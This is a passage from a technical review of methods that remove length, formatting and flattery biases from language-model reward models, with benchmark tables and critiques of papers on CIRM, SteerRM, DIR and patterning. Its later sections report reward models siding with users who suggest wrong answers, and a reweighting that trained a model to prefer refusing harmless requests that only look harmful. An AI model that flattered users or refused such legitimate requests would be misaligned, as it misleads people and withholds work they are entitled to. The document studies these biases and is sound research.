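4. When scoring new answers, set the selected neurons to their medians and let the rest of the model run as usual.

The method estimates what the two scores would be if both answers had the same amount of each feature. With m* for the medians, the difference in reward becomes r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*), known in causal analysis as a controlled direct effect. This removes the bias only if the selected neurons carry the features' influence on the score. A high correlation with length does not guarantee that, because other neurons may carry the same information, or a selected neuron may have little effect on the reward.

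Shinoda and colleagues chose k separately for each feature, using the same 500 examples. They settled on 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the model's total) for GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters built on Google's Gemma 2, and only 1,900 (0.085%) for FsfairX.

### Why RewardBench and RM-Bench disagree

The next table gives their results. On RewardBench, agreeing and conflicting pairs refer to length.

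| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench, agreeing | RewardBench, conflicting | RewardBench, all | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| + length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| + local regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| + CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
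| GRM | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| + length penalty | 88.1 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| + local regression | 90.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| + CIRM | 90.2 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Local regression left FsfairX's overall RM-Bench score unchanged, but its Hard score rose by 30.3 points while its Easy score fell by 28.8 and its Normal score by 1.6. The method did raise FsfairX's RewardBench score, by 3.4 points.

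Both results are possible because the benchmarks contain different mixtures of pairs. The published RewardBench percentages are consistent with 885 agreeing pairs and 1,210 conflicting ones. On those counts, local regression got 15 fewer agreeing pairs right and 97 more conflicting ones, and the net gain of 82 is enough to explain the higher score. RM-Bench has as many Easy comparisons as Hard ones, so a loss on one and a similar gain on the other cancel out.

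Differences between the two benchmarks' pairs may explain why FsfairX lost 29 points on RM-Bench's Easy pairs but less than two on RewardBench's agreeing pairs. RM-Bench's right and wrong answers often differ by a single detail, so their scores may differ little on content, while the style versions can differ greatly in length. Subtracting a length bonus then reverses many decisions. RewardBench has more pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and in 60% of its pairs the lengths differ by less than 600 characters.

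*Patterning in Practice* defines the goal of debiasing as lower Easy accuracy and higher Hard accuracy, and local regression did very well by that definition. But Easy accuracy ended up 14 points below Normal, and Hard accuracy six points above it. The corrected FsfairX penalises rich style on RM-Bench. RewardBench doesn't reveal this penalty because the better answer in most of its comparisons is the shorter one.

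GRM showed the opposite pattern, with its overall RM-Bench score rising by 0.9 points and its RewardBench score falling by 0.25. Local regression brought all three RM-Bench splits close to 70%, which is nearly ideal for a model that no longer uses style. On RewardBench, GRM was almost equally accurate on agreeing and conflicting pairs before the correction, so there was little length preference to remove. After the correction, it judged six more agreeing pairs correctly and 12 fewer conflicting ones, as though the regression had added a small reward for length. GRM's scores on these answers probably declined slightly with length, and the regression flattens downward slopes as well as upward ones. The net loss of six pairs could also be due to chance.

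Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a likely reason for the overcorrection in FsfairX. They used five other reward models to score 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. Across all the answers, local regression reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and in three of the five models the correlation changed from positive to negative. Some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to get higher or lower scores, so a curve fitted to all the answers mixes differences between prompts with the effect of length. This can lead to the wrong correction when a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, as reward models usually do.

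### CIRM's claim to avoid the trade-off

Shinoda and colleagues point out that CIRM improved accuracy on both agreeing and conflicting length pairs for both models. The improvements are tiny. FsfairX got one more pair of each kind correct, and GRM got two more agreeing pairs and one more conflicting pair correct.

CIRM can have a larger effect on RM-Bench because both models score about 40 points higher on Easy than on Hard. With FsfairX, however, Easy rose by 0.5 points and Hard fell by 0.8, which slightly widened the gap. The Easy score did not drop because CIRM did not debias the model. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the search selected too few neurons in FsfairX, which is plausible given that it selected more than ten times as many in GRM.

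With GRM, CIRM did reduce the gap, raising Hard accuracy by 1.9 points and Normal by 0.4 while lowering Easy by 0.5. The length penalty raised Hard by 5.6 points and lowered Easy by 2.7. If both effects scale with the penalty's strength, a penalty one third as strong would gain about 1.9 points on Hard, the same as CIRM, and lose about 0.9 on Easy. CIRM's loss on Easy would be 0.4 points smaller, which is too little to show that it avoids the trade-off. A fair test would strengthen CIRM's intervention until it gained as much on Hard as the other methods, and then compare the losses on Easy.

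### Training chat models on the corrected preferences

A reward model's errors matter mainly because they affect the chat models trained with it. Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the trained model's answers to its own. The length-controlled version estimates what that rate would be if the answers were equally long.

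| AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled / raw (%) | Llama 3, GRM | Llama 3, FsfairX | Gemma 2, GRM | Gemma 2, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37.5 / 47.5 | 37.8 / 49.7 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 55.3 / 58.6 |
| Length penalty | 44.5 / 40.2 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 61.0 / 54.6 |
| Local regression | 39.8 / 47.6 | 43.1 / 47.1 | 59.9 / 55.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 |
| CIRM | 41.9 / 50.1 | 39.5 / 51.2 | 59.2 / 56.6 | 57.8 / 60.5 |

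CIRM won all eight comparisons on the raw score, but the penalty or local regression beat it in seven of them when the score was controlled for length. The judge tends to favour longer answers. The penalty and the regression shortened the answers, in one case from 2,193 characters to 1,571, while CIRM barely changed their length and so kept any advantage from length in the raw score.

The evidence that CIRM improved on the uncorrected reward models is stronger. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four settings, and its raw win rate rose in three, with answers about as long as before. For FsfairX, though, CIRM hardly changed the preferences recorded in the benchmarks or the new training data. The corrected model chose the longer answer in 63.4% of the DPO pairs, compared with 63.2% for the uncorrected model. The table doesn't report the spread between training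 runs, and differences of two points may partly reflect chance.

Huang and colleagues found larger length-controlled gains for local regression, about 9.5 points with Llama 3 and 7 with Gemma 2. They also tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, skills that have little to do with length. DPO lowered the average score, for example from 63.7 to 55.3 for Gemma 2 with FsfairX, but the drop was smaller when the reward was corrected for length with either the penalty or local regression.

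### Suppressing formatting features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it can damage a model's judgement of content. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *SteerRM* by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and can turn those features back into approximate activations. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks around bold text. *SteerRM* uses autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer, which other researchers had trained on the Llama base model.

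1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers with Markdown, each with a second version that keeps the words and drops the markup.
2. For each pair, the method computes how much more active each autoencoder feature is with Markdown than without it.
3. It scores each feature by its average increase divided by its variance across pairs, after putting both on a common scale. A high score means that the feature responds to Markdown strongly and consistently.
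4. It selects the ten best features from the first ten layers.
5. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these features to zero and replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

| RM-Bench accuracy, before → after (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
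| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| RewardBench 2 model, from base Llama | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| RewardBench 2 model, from instruct Llama | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

Every model gained on Hard, by 7.3 points on average, and lost on Easy, by 5.1. Similarly, a Gemma-based reward model gained 5.7 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on Easy. The Easy score stayed well above Normal in all of them, so SteerRM removed only part of the style preference. This is expected, because the method targets only Markdown and RM-Bench's richer answers are usually longer too.

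Normal accuracy also fell in all six Llama models, by one point on average. Such a consistent fall suggests a slight loss in judging content, although Sun and colleagues regard accuracy as stable. The autoencoders may be responsible, because they reproduce activations imperfectly. In the paper's tests, reconstructing one of the first ten layers shifted the reward by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points even with no feature suppressed. The main comparison doesn't include a run with reconstruction alone, which would separate this effect from that of suppressing features.

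The SteerRM paper includes a cruder intervention, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every answer. This raised Skywork's Hard score to 81.5%, compared with 56.5% for SteerRM. But its Easy score fell to 20.8%, and its Normal score fell to 54.0%, which is close to guessing. The subtraction changes a plain answer as much as a heavily formatted one, and the average difference probably contains more than formatting.

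SteerRM can do similar damage when its features come from a different model. Sun and colleagues selected features using Skywork and suppressed them in Tulu 3. Tulu 3's Hard score rose by 28.4 points, but its Easy score fell by 37.7 and its Normal score by 10.4. The two models represent Markdown in similar features, but Tulu 3 seems to use those features for other judgements too.

### The mix of pairs each correction needs

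A correction raises overall accuracy when the share of agreeing pairs is below the break-even share, gain / (gain + loss). The last two columns show the result of applying each correction's changes on Easy and Hard to WebGPT, where the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, and to RLCD, where it wins 63.1% of the time.

| Correction and model | Loss on Easy | Gain on Hard | Break-even share (%) | Overall change, WebGPT | Overall change, RLCD |
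|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local regression, FsfairX | 28.8 | 30.3 | 51.2 | −2.6 | −7.0 |
| Local regression, GRM | 17.2 | 21.3 | 55.4 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Length penalty, FsfairX | 6.0 | 9.7 | 61.7 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Length penalty, GRM | 2.7 | 5.6 | 67.5 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| SteerRM, Skywork | 5.0 | 9.2 | 64.8 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| SteerRM, average of six models | 5.1 | 7.3 | 58.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| CIRM, GRM | 0.5 | 1.9 | 79.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

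Local regression on FsfairX produces a net gain only if fewer than about 51% of pairs are agreeing. None of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured has a share that low, but RewardBench does, at about 42%. SteerRM on Skywork breaks even at 65%, which is higher than the share in any of the Singhal datasets, but its six-model average of 59% is in the middle of their range. CIRM has the highest break-even share because it lost so little on Easy, but that share is very uncertain because it is computed from changes of only 0.5 and 1.9 points.

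The milder corrections did better here than the strong one. As a correction grows, it first reverses decisions that depended mostly on style, then those that content clearly influenced, so each further gain on Hard tends to bring a larger loss on Easy. The overall changes are only rough guides, especially for SteerRM, which also lost about a point on same-style pairs. SteerRM also targets Markdown, whereas the shares from WebGPT and RLCD concern length.

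### Effects on other style features

Length corrections often change other style preferences, because long answers tend to have more paragraphs and bold text. When FsfairX chose the DPO pairs, the preferred answer had more bold text in 67.1% of the pairs where the amounts differed. Local regression lowered this share to 61.3%, although it uses only length. With CIRM, which targets bold text directly, the share rose to 68.3%, and the shares for length, paragraphs and exclamation marks also rose slightly.

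The RewardBench results are similar. Local regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 71.1% to 78.4% on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, and CIRM raised it to 72.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 97 pairs, in which case the gains would be seven pairs and one pair. CIRM also lowered both models' accuracy by about one percentage point on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the interventions for different features interfere with one another.

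CIRM worked better on GRM. The share of preferred answers with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, and the share with more paragraphs fell from 55.9% to 52.1%. Correcting GRM for length had the unwanted effect of increasing the chat model's use of exclamation marks. After DPO, Gemma 2 used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer with the uncorrected GRM, 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with local regression. Neither length correction raised the number with FsfairX.

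Huang and colleagues also used local regression to correct for Markdown (headers, lists and bold text), which raised RewardBench scores by 1.9 points on average. Correcting for Markdown and length together raised them by 2.6 points, less than the 2.9 from correcting for length alone. The two features overlap, so correcting for one leaves less of the other to remove.

### Biases that a single direction can remove

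Fein and colleagues tested a wider range of biases with linear probes. For each bias, they collected pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a concise and a wordy solution to the same maths problem. The probe p is the difference between the average final-layer activations of the two groups, scaled to length one. The correction removes the part of each activation h that lies along this direction:

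h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the reward is a weighted sum of the final activations, r = w · h, as in most reward models, the corrected reward is

r′ = w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

The correction therefore works like a length penalty, but it uses the model's internal measure of wordiness instead of a character count. The factor w · p sets the correction's size and sign, so it lowers the reward for wordy answers if the model favours them and raises it if the model penalises them.

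That second case was common. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers of about 184 words with right answers of 171, and then with wordy versions of the right answers averaging 477. The oldest of the five models, built on DeBERTa, chose the right answer far more often when it was wordy. The four newer models chose it less often when it was wordy, perhaps because their developers had already tried to remove a preference for length.

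| Accuracy, before → after (%) | Right answer concise, length probe | Right answer wordy, length probe | RewardBench 2, length probe | RewardBench 2, all probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 26.4 → 24.2 | 26.4 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 69.8 → 69.0 | 69.8 → 68.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 85.4 → 85.4 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
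| RewardBench 2 model, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 89.4 → 89.5 | 89.4 → 88.9 |

After correction, DeBERTa's accuracy fell 37 points from 83.7% when the right answer was the wordy one. This was little loss of real skill, because the model was at chance when the answers were about equally long, so its 83.7% had come from favoring longer answers. The newer models became more accurate when the right answer was wordy and stayed as accurate when it was concise.

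Removing the direction strengthened the bias towards longer answers outside maths. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Llama model that Malik and colleagues trained. A model can apparently penalise wordiness in maths while favouring longer answers elsewhere, and one direction learned from maths problems cannot correct both. The correction worked better for choosing among 64 answers to the same prompt, where it raised average accuracy on held-out maths problems from 62.1% to 62.8%, while local regression lowered it to 61.2%.

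The correction also reduced the models' bias against hedging. Before it, all five models gave lower scores to answers that began with an expression of uncertainty, even when the answer was wrong and the hedge was appropriate. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by about 23 points on average, and removing the direction nearly eliminated this drop. The trade-off appeared here too, because a correct answer should score at least as high without a hedge as with one. Among the answers it had ranked correctly on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version 99.7% of the time before the correction and 65.4% after it.

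The correction worked less consistently on bias from the position of the right answer. In multiple-choice questions, it made accuracy more even across positions for three of the five models, most of all for DeBERTa.

Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the reward models sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model sided with wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after it. Correct suggestions helped the model on 57.0% of the questions it had judged wrongly by itself before the correction, and on 16.8% after it. The models' activations seem to represent agreement with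 the user and useful information about the answer along the same direction.

The reward models also tended to score an answer higher or lower depending on which language model's style it resembled. The correlations between score and style averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37 in one case. Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant because no single direction captures it. A linear classifier could partly recognise the styles from the activations, and removing the direction it used did not consistently make them harder to recognise. For length, by contrast, removing one direction usually reduced a classifier's accuracy to near chance.

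The corrections lowered scores on RewardBench 2 only slightly. Fein and colleagues report an average of 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all of them combined, and averaging the rounded scores for each model gives 70.2% and 69.2%. They test only whether the loss is smaller than five points, which is a generous margin because the top five models on the leaderboard are separated by about that much. Including DeBERTa also makes the average loss look smaller, because DeBERTa scores close to the 25% expected from guessing and has almost no room to fall. The other four models lost one point on average, and the Llama model from Malik's group lost 1.9.

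## Reward models debiased during training

Debiasing during training tries to keep a reward model from learning a preference for style, whereas correcting a finished model requires working out which part of each score comes from style. Most of the NLI methods likewise tried to keep models from learning shortcuts during training. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made the most direct transfer from NLI in *Loose lips sink ships*, where they trained a reward model in a product of experts with a second model meant to capture only length.

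### Product of experts for preference pairs

Let a be the main model's score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one, and let b be the same difference for the length expert. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two models give the better answer probabilities of sigmoid(a) and sigmoid(b). A product of experts multiplies these and rescales the result:

e = sigmoid(a) · sigmoid(b) / [sigmoid(a) · sigmoid(b) + sigmoid(−a) · sigmoid(−b)]

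Since sigmoid(−a) = exp(−a) · sigmoid(a), dividing the top and bottom by sigmoid(a) · sigmoid(b) leaves

e = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b))) = sigmoid(a + b)

Multiplying preference probabilities is therefore the same as adding rewards. The loss, −log sigmoid(a + b), pushes a up in proportion to 1 − sigmoid(a + b). Suppose the main model gives both answers the same score, so a = 0. Without the length expert, the push would be 0.5. If the expert gives the longer answer a 90% chance of being preferred, b is 2.2 when the preferred answer is longer and −2.2 when it is shorter, which makes the push 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. As in NLI, the main model learns little from examples that the bias already predicts correctly.

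Shen and colleagues print a different formula, which multiplies the rewards and passes the result through a softmax, keeping each value between 0 and 1. Two such values differ by at most 1, so the combined model could never give the better answer more than a 73% chance. The formula also takes logarithms of rewards, which are undefined when a reward is negative. It may be loose notation for the sum above.

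The main model had 7 billion parameters and the length expert had 560 million. To keep it from learning much besides length, the expert was given a higher learning rate, and random noise was added to its word vectors. The noise makes the words harder to identify but doesn't change how many there are. Both models trained together, and only the main one scored answers afterwards.

Debiasing did not lower held-out preference accuracy. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, the accuracy of the version built on the language model BLOOMZ rose from 66.9% to 67.5%. However, the paper doesn't report separate results for pairs where length agrees with the preference and pairs where it conflicts, so a gain on one kind could have offset a loss on the other. The length expert alone scored about 66.6%, which is too high for a model that uses only length. The longer answer is preferred just 58%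 of the time in a subset of HH that other researchers measured, so the expert had probably learned a good deal about content too.

The debiasing was also uneven across models. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Still, reinforcement learning with the debiased reward shortened Alpaca's answers to HH prompts from an average of 689 to 586. Human judges compared these answers with those from ordinary training and gave the debiased model 57.5% of the points, counting a tie as half a point.

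### Held-out accuracy by length

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, supply the missing split. Their method first learns the shape of the length preference and then trains the reward model to lose it:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way, so that it acquires a length preference.
2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length to produce scores that correlate as closely as possible with the rewards.
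3. Continue training the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, the size of the correlation between its rewards r and the small network's output r̂.
4. Switch between the two models every eight steps, so that the small network keeps up as the preference changes.

Reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly. The small network can fit this curve, but a fixed penalty per token would correct short answers too little or long ones too much.

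Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 HH pairs and tested on 5,000 other HH pairs. They also re-ran ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. ODIN discourages a linear correlation between quality and length.

| Held-out accuracy (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: all | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Gemma 2 9B: all | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter |
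|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

As with the NLI models, every correction lowered accuracy on agreeing pairs and raised it on conflicting ones. Bias fitting changed both the most. It lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points with Qwen and raised it by 0.9 points with Gemma.

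The break-even rule accounts for the difference. With Qwen, bias fitting lost 7.1 points on agreeing pairs and gained 8.8 on conflicting ones, so it breaks even when 55% of pairs are agreeing. With Gemma, it lost 11.8 and gained 18.8, so it breaks even at 61%. The actual share is 58%, so Qwen lost accuracy overall and Gemma gained. Ordinary Gemma had also relied more heavily on length, since it did worse than guessing when the better answer was shorter, and this left more errors to correct. The overall changes are small, though. Qwen's loss amounts to about 20 of the 5,000 test pairs, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

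Zhao and colleagues do not see the loss on agreeing pairs as a loss of skill, but they concede that people may really prefer longer answers when they want detail.

Chat models trained with the corrected rewards did better. For Qwen, direct preference optimization with labels from the bias-fitted reward model raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and the raw win rate from 61.7% to 67.3%, while answers shrank from 1,089 to 757 characters. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 17.4% to 19.0%. Qwen improved even though the reward model's held-out accuracy was slightly lower, which suggests that held-out accuracy is an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness for training.

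### Removing length from the model's activations

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, debias the reward model's activations as well as its scores. Their method, DIR, penalises the mutual information between the activations and a shortcut. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another, including relationships that correlation misses.

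For each pair, a small classifier q sees Δh, the difference between the final activations for the better and the worse answer. It predicts a label c, which records whether the better answer is the longer one. In a batch of B pairs, the penalty is an estimated upper bound on the mutual information:

D = (1/B) Σᵢ [log q(cᵢ | Δhᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | Δhᵢ)]

The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus D times a chosen strength, while the classifier keeps training to predict c. Suppose half the better answers in a batch are longer. If the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, D is log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or about 1.1. If it can only give each label 0.5, D is zero. DIR therefore tries directly to make the shortcut harder to read from the model's activations. Mendelson and Belinkov found, using probes, that NLI debiasing usually didn't do this.

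Li and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork-Reward-Preference, which has about 77,000 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.53 after ordinary training and 0.47 with DIR, so much of the length preference remained. Its origin is unclear, because the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707, including prompts). A few very long rejected answers could produce those averages even if the longer answer was usually preferred. The preference may also have been present in the language model before reward training began.

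They tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 10 and report RM-Bench scores for two of them.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, strength 1 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 70.1 |
| DIR, strength 10 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

The paper's totals, 69.35 for the weaker penalty and 70.18 for the stronger, don't show that the stronger penalty is better overall, because they were calculated differently. The first is the mean of the four domain scores, and the second is the mean of the three splits. The two means should agree on RM-Bench, but they differ by 0.8 points for strength 1, so at least one published score is probably wrong. On the splits, the stronger penalty scored 14 points lower on Easy, 2.3 lower on Normal and 16.5 higher on Hard.

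Li and colleagues nevertheless prefer strength 1. They judged the strengths by RewardBench accuracy and remaining bias, and described 10 as too strong because the penalty then dominates training. The two benchmarks seem to favour different strengths. RM-Bench's total barely changes when a gain on either Easy or Hard comes with a loss on the other, so a reader who saw only that total would choose the strength that Li and colleagues rejected.

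Their test with two shortcuts at once gives a cleaner comparison. They took HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers. In 40% or 80% of the pairs, one answer received the phrase, and in 70% of those pairs it was the preferred answer.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | 40% of pairs: Easy | Normal | Hard | 80% of pairs: Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
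| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 72.8 | 39.9 | 88.8 | 71.0 | 37.6 |
| DIR, length | 88.7 | 72.4 | 44.3 | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.8 |
| DIR, length and flattery | 88.0 | 75.1 | 46.9 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 45.2 |

Here DIR gained between four and eight points on Hard and lost at most about one point on Easy, a far better trade-off than at strength 10. It left most of the gap between Easy and Hard in place, so the trade-off may be better partly because the correction was mild. Three of the four corrected models also gained about two points on Normal, where removing a style preference should have no effect.

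The flattery tests make it less clear why accuracy rose. When the phrase was usually attached to the worse answer in training and was also attached to worse answers in the test, relying on it would have helped, so ignoring it should have lowered accuracy. DIR instead raised accuracy from 88.9% to 93.9%. Accuracy also rose when the phrase was equally common in better and worse answers and so predicted nothing. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from a general effect of the extra penalty on training, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the paper reports no spread between runs.

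Adding a length penalty to the flattery penalty lowered accuracy on the flattery tests. When 40% of training pairs contained the phrase, accuracy was 83.6% after ordinary training, 88.0% with the flattery penalty alone and 85.6% with both penalties, so the length penalty removed about half of the gain. When 80% of pairs contained the phrase, adding the length penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

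To test formatting bias, Li and colleagues added false preferences for bold text and lists to a filtered set of 71,600 pairs. The false preferences made up about 2% of the training data, yet the ordinary model preferred bold text in 89% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. DIR brought both rates close to 50%. It also lowered accuracy on one section of RewardBench from 98.3% to 93.0% and raised it on three others by 6.5 to 8.7 points.

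### Choosing a weight for every training pair

Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, calculates how much weight to give each training pair to produce a desired change in benchmark scores. It does not require a definition of the shortcut.

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way. Here it was Gemma 2 9B, trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs.
2. Draw 400 slightly altered copies of the trained model, using a sampling method that adds noise to gradient descent.
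3. For every copy, compute the loss on each training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench.
4. Estimate how each pair affects each part from the way their losses vary together across the copies.
5. Solve for the weights that should produce the desired changes, and train a new model with them.

The quantity in the fourth step is the susceptibility:

χᵢⱼ = −Cov(φᵢ, ℓⱼ − L)

Here φᵢ is the loss on benchmark part i, ℓⱼ the loss on training pair j and L the average training loss. If copies that fit a pair well also do well on Hard, the covariance is positive and χ negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The weight of pair j is then

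ρⱼ = 1 + α · (χ⁺ d)ⱼ

where d lists the desired changes, α sets the strength and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which finds the smallest overall adjustment that fits the request. When a weight comes out negative, Wang and colleagues swap the preferred and rejected answers and use the weight's absolute value. At these strengths the linear approximation no longer holds, so they rely on it for the direction of the change and tune its size by trial.

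The main target was d = (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. A finer target specified similar changes separately for five kinds of prompt, with no change on Normal. The table gives means over five training runs, with standard errors for the changes.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Main target | Change | Finer target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 ± 1.4 | 82.0 | −5.6 ± 0.9 |
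| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 ± 0.4 | 71.2 | +0.6 ± 0.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | 52.6 | +10.2 ± 1.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 ± 0.4 | 68.6 | +1.7 ± 0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 ± 0.4 | 73.1 | −4.3 ± 0.5 |

The target includes a fall in Easy accuracy, so that fall can't count as evidence that debiasing must lower Easy accuracy. A target that specified only better Hard scores would test that more directly. The gains also need caution, because the same RM-Bench prompts define the target and measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although Wang and colleagues looked at it while choosing their targets. The finer target's overall gain on RM-Bench came with a loss more than twice as large on RewardBench 2, which one might expect if that target partly fits the training data to the peculiarities of RM-Bench.

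Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2-point gain in Hard accuracy with the 10.3 points SteerRM gained on Tulu 3. But SteerRM lost only 5.5 points on Easy there, so the larger Hard gain isn't evidence of a better trade-off between the two. Patterning compares better with a cruder method they also tested, weighting the pairs by length alone, which pushed Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than patterning did.

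### A loss traced to short refusals

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of prompt.

| Change on Easy / Normal / Hard (points) | Main target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 / +1.1 / +36.0 | −2.0 / +4.5 / +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 / +0.7 / +0.3 | −2.1 / −0.2 / +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 / −2.2 / +13.7 | −17.2 / −1.8 / +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | −6.3 / +0.7 / +2.9 | −0.9 / −0.6 / +0.8 |
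| Harmless requests that look harmful | −44.1 / −16.8 / +14.2 | −1.7 / +1.0 / +9.8 |

In chat, the main target removed the style preference almost completely, with Easy and Hard accuracy both ending near 66%. In code, it changed almost nothing. It did the most damage on requests that only look harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal. Easy accuracy there fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Normal accuracy also fell by 17 points, which indicates that the model became worse at judging content.

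Because every training pair has its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They suspected pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal and the preferred one is much longer, because a crude correction for length would discount them. In 2,112 pairs, under 3% of the data, the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had negative weights, which trained the new model to prefer the refusal. Comparison with other pairs of similar lengths suggested that length explained about 60% of the low weights.

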